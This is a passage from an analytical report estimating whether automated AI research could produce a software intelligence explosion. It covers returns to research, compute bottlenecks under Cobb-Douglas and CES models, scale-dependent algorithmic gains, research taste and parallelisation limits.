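| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | None |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1–4 |
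| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision and judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly inference efficiency, staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, while the other statistical ranges are 90% intervals. The estimates agree partly because they share data. For instance, Erdil and colleagues' figure for computer vision and Tadepalli's average both use the nine-month doubling time for that field.

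### From task lengths to capability

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from the length of tasks that AI can do. The evaluation organisation METR measures this length as a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and no longer ones, and that longer tasks are rarer, following a power law. With the fitted exponent of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

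Only part of this growth would continue if chips stayed fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, which gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22. The median is lower, at 2.01, because most plausible values of the exponent and σ are below their baseline values.

The exponent is the least certain part of the estimate. It comes from 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last for months. Including tasks that took one hour or more lowers the exponent to 0.52, but the capability returns would still be about 1.4. They would also be about 1.4 with the original exponent if σ were zero, meaning that no task could make up for another. With both the lower exponent and a σ of zero, the returns fall below one.

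### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli randomly draws 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough in 49% of the draws. Only capability does in 37%, only efficiency does in 7%, and neither does in 7%. Efficiency has lower returns than capability in 80% of the draws.

The 49% is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli adds that the data from past AI development is too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model were exactly right. The model also leaves out experimental compute, treats better-than-human research judgement only as extra efficiency, and assumes that humans always do some tasks. If AI did every task, only the efficiency condition would remain, and it holds in 56% of draws.

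Tadepalli measures each input's importance by how much of the variation in whether an explosion occurs would disappear, on average, if that input were known exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variation. All the other inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from interactions between efficiency and those inputs. Efficiency matters most because its returns are so close to one that modest changes reverse the outcome, and because its growth rate is so poorly known. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

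Even so, the simulation probably understates this uncertainty. Its 95% range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, reflects the error margins of the four sources but not the disagreement between them. One source reports a rate of 0.09, but the simulation almost never produces a rate that low.

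## Whether fixed computing power stops the feedback loop

An r above one may still not be enough for a software intelligence explosion, because the estimates of r come from years when AI companies added both researchers and chips. Computing power accounts for about three quarters of the growth in OpenAI's research effort that underlies Ho and Whitfill's estimate that r is 0.96. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed and better software increases only the amount of research labour.

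### Multiplying one input out of two

Ho and Whitfill correct for this by splitting research effort into experimental compute, K, and labour, L:

E = K^w L^(1−w)

Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. A 1% increase in compute raises research effort by w%, and OpenAI's budget suggests that w is about two thirds. Under full automation, L grows in proportion to A while K stays the same, so the growth rate of software is proportional to

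A^(λ(1−w) − β)

Progress therefore accelerates only if (1 − w)r exceeds one. If w is two thirds, r has to exceed three. At that weight, (1 − w)r is 0.63 for the language model estimate of r (1.89), 0.42 for the computer vision estimate (1.26), and 0.32 for the OpenAI estimate (0.96). Even at the lowest weight that Ho and Whitfill consider, 0.59, the language model figure is still only 0.77.

If software progressed faster in the past than Ho and Whitfill assume, these numbers would be higher, but probably not by enough. Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency improved about threefold a year, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold. A tenfold annual gain would raise the OpenAI estimate to 2.0, or 0.67 after the correction. The corrected estimate would reach one only if efficiency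 had improved more than thirtyfold a year.

The weight given to compute is less certain than the arithmetic, because a budget share measures an input's contribution only if the company gets as much research as possible for its money. A company that buys chips before it needs them, or because an investor supplies them cheaply, will look more dependent on compute than it is.

The correction also allows a large one-time jump in the pace of progress. If automation multiplied research labour by 1,000, research effort would rise tenfold, and the pace of progress would too if λ were one. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

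### A ceiling on speed

In the Cobb-Douglas form, enough labour can produce any pace of progress. Sceptics doubt this, because at some point researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. A more general formula allows for that:

E = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements. In that case, as L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and research effort approaches a ceiling. If both inputs start at one, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ) times the initial effort.

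| ρ | σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 0 | 1 | None | None |

A value of −0.4 matches one well-known estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If it also held for AI research, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold, and progress would slow after that.

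Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that factories are a poor guide because the ratio of labour to capital in such studies varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

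These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide a better one. Davidson estimates that ρ is likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. Abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. But the two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is. The inference also depends on equal weights. With two thirds of the weight on compute, a ceiling of 30 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12.

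Within this range, Davidson expects compute to matter little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The formula partly supports this for the speed of research. At ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times at ρ = 0. The effect on the feedback loop is more serious, because the next doubling of labour adds only 14% to research speed, compared with 41% at ρ = 0. Acceleration would therefore require an r of about five instead of two, and it can stop when research is running at only a third of its maximum speed, which is 32 times the original. Davidson's own forecast is a cautious 10% to 40% chance that software alone multiplies effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year.

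Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both research inputs then grow with software efficiency (A), so fixed computing power no longer puts a ceiling on progress.

This doesn't rescue the estimates from the Cobb-Douglas correction, however. Past software gains made past experiments cheaper too, so a consistent calculation has to count them in historical research effort. OpenAI's effort then grew at a rate of about 1.9 instead of 1.15, which lowers r from 0.96 to 0.58. The threshold is now one instead of three, so r is closer to it than before. But with g_A, g_K and g_L as the growth rates of software, compute and labour, both methods reduce to the same condition for acceleration:

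(1 − w)g_A > w g_K + (1 − w)g_L

Counting experiments instead of chips can therefore remove a hard ceiling, but under Cobb-Douglas it never changes the verdict.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Reducing the compute an experiment needs helps less if researchers can learn what works at the frontier only from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. When software improves, a company can use the gain to train a more capable frontier model, and an experiment at that level still takes the same share of its chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ both with and without the requirement that experiments be near frontier size.

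The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs buys more of whichever input gets cheaper, and σ measures how strongly it responds. In the first version, research combines staff with raw computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ is estimated at 2.58. At that value the two inputs are good substitutes, and the ordinary threshold of one for r applies.

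In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted spending towards compute, as they would if the experiments were essential. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the result is effectively zero, which means extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require β below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

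The second result rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts the same series on both sides of the regression, which largely explains why the fit is so good (an R² of 0.98). Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for 2024, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

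The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below one means the inputs are complements. Still, 0.89 is close enough to one to be consistent with Cobb-Douglas. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Software gains that need scale

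A fixed supply of chips could also limit progress if new algorithms pay off only in larger training runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and found little sign that the size of the gain depended on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by removing innovations from small language models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested produced only about an eightfold gain.

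Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced. Transformers needed about an eighth of the computation LSTMs did to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the innovations in the study give a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, which both matter more in larger training runs, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

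This is a long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million parameters to runs of about 10^22 operations, and the result is sensitive to the LSTM measurements. But if it is roughly right, part of what researchers recorded as software progress came from bigger training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that this would make the estimates of r too high for a world with fixed compute. It also weakens another of Davidson's arguments, that software progress did not slow over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Growing training runs could have kept the measured rate up while the discovery of new algorithms slowed.

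Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A catches up with T, and capability then stays at T² until the company gets more chips. They also offer a less pessimistic reading, in which researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow, and would look for different ones if their stock of chips were fixed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that gains at a fixed compute budget could be larger when that budget is large.

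Dependence on scale also makes good ideas harder to recognise. An innovation that helps only in large runs can look modest or even harmful in a small experiment, so a company short of compute may never discover its value.

Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only up to 2023, which leaves out reasoning models and newer work on reinforcement learning. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models need much more compute to run. On a fixed stock of chips, a company could therefore run fewer AI researchers. The gains from reasoning models and newer reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, but they did not test this.

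### Choosing better experiments

AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experimental compute by wasting less of it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes research taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency. Taste here means the judgement to pick a promising problem and a good way to approach it. Some evidence suggests that AI systems are acquiring it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of AI research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These figures don't measure how much compute the better choices saved.

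If better research taste made experiments twice as productive, research effort would rise by about 59% in the Cobb-Douglas model with w at two thirds. The feedback loop depends on whether experiments keep getting more productive as software improves. Starting from an r of 1.89, progress would accelerate if each doubling of A also made experiments about 23% more productive, beyond the gains already in the historical record. Starting from 0.96, their productivity would have to more than double each time. Research taste trained on small experiments may also fail for ideas that work only in large runs.

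Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. This avoids the question of substitution, because the measurement would already include any drag from scarce experimental compute. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that progress would accelerate on its own if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive after the index had risen roughly 16 points since early 2025, which works out to about 9% a point. The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate such gains and because productivity on human tasks is only part of research effort. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each point is growing, so it could still reach the threshold later.

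### Work that cannot happen all at once

More chips would not remove every bottleneck. The law of motion lets any amount of research happen in parallel, a flaw that Ho and Whitfill noted and that Trammell (2026) examines in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell argues that today's tools limit how much research effort can be useful at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Similarly, many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need ways to divide the work and learn from each other's results.

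Better tools, such as faster chips, accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise this limit. Whether an explosion occurs then depends partly on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the conventional result holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may lead to faster exponential growth that never accelerates further. So an r above one no longer shows that an explosion will happen, though an r below one still rules it out when inputs are fixed.

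Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. AI systems may start with an advantage because copies can share code, records and context immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

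A related limit is the time each round of improvement takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time, meaning how long AI needs to produce a better version of itself that can start on the next round. The law of motion assumes continuous feedback, which is why it can imply infinite progress by a finite date. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so progress can't become infinite by then, however large the gain from each round. It can still grow faster than exponentially.

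Suppose software doubles in each round and the first round takes two years. If each round took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into four years. But large training runs can take three months or more. If three months were the minimum for a round, the fourth round would reach it. Software would then keep doubling every three months, a sixteenfold gain each year, until diminishing returns or physical limits slowed it down. Some loops are much faster, such as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Ord warns that even without a singularity, a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.
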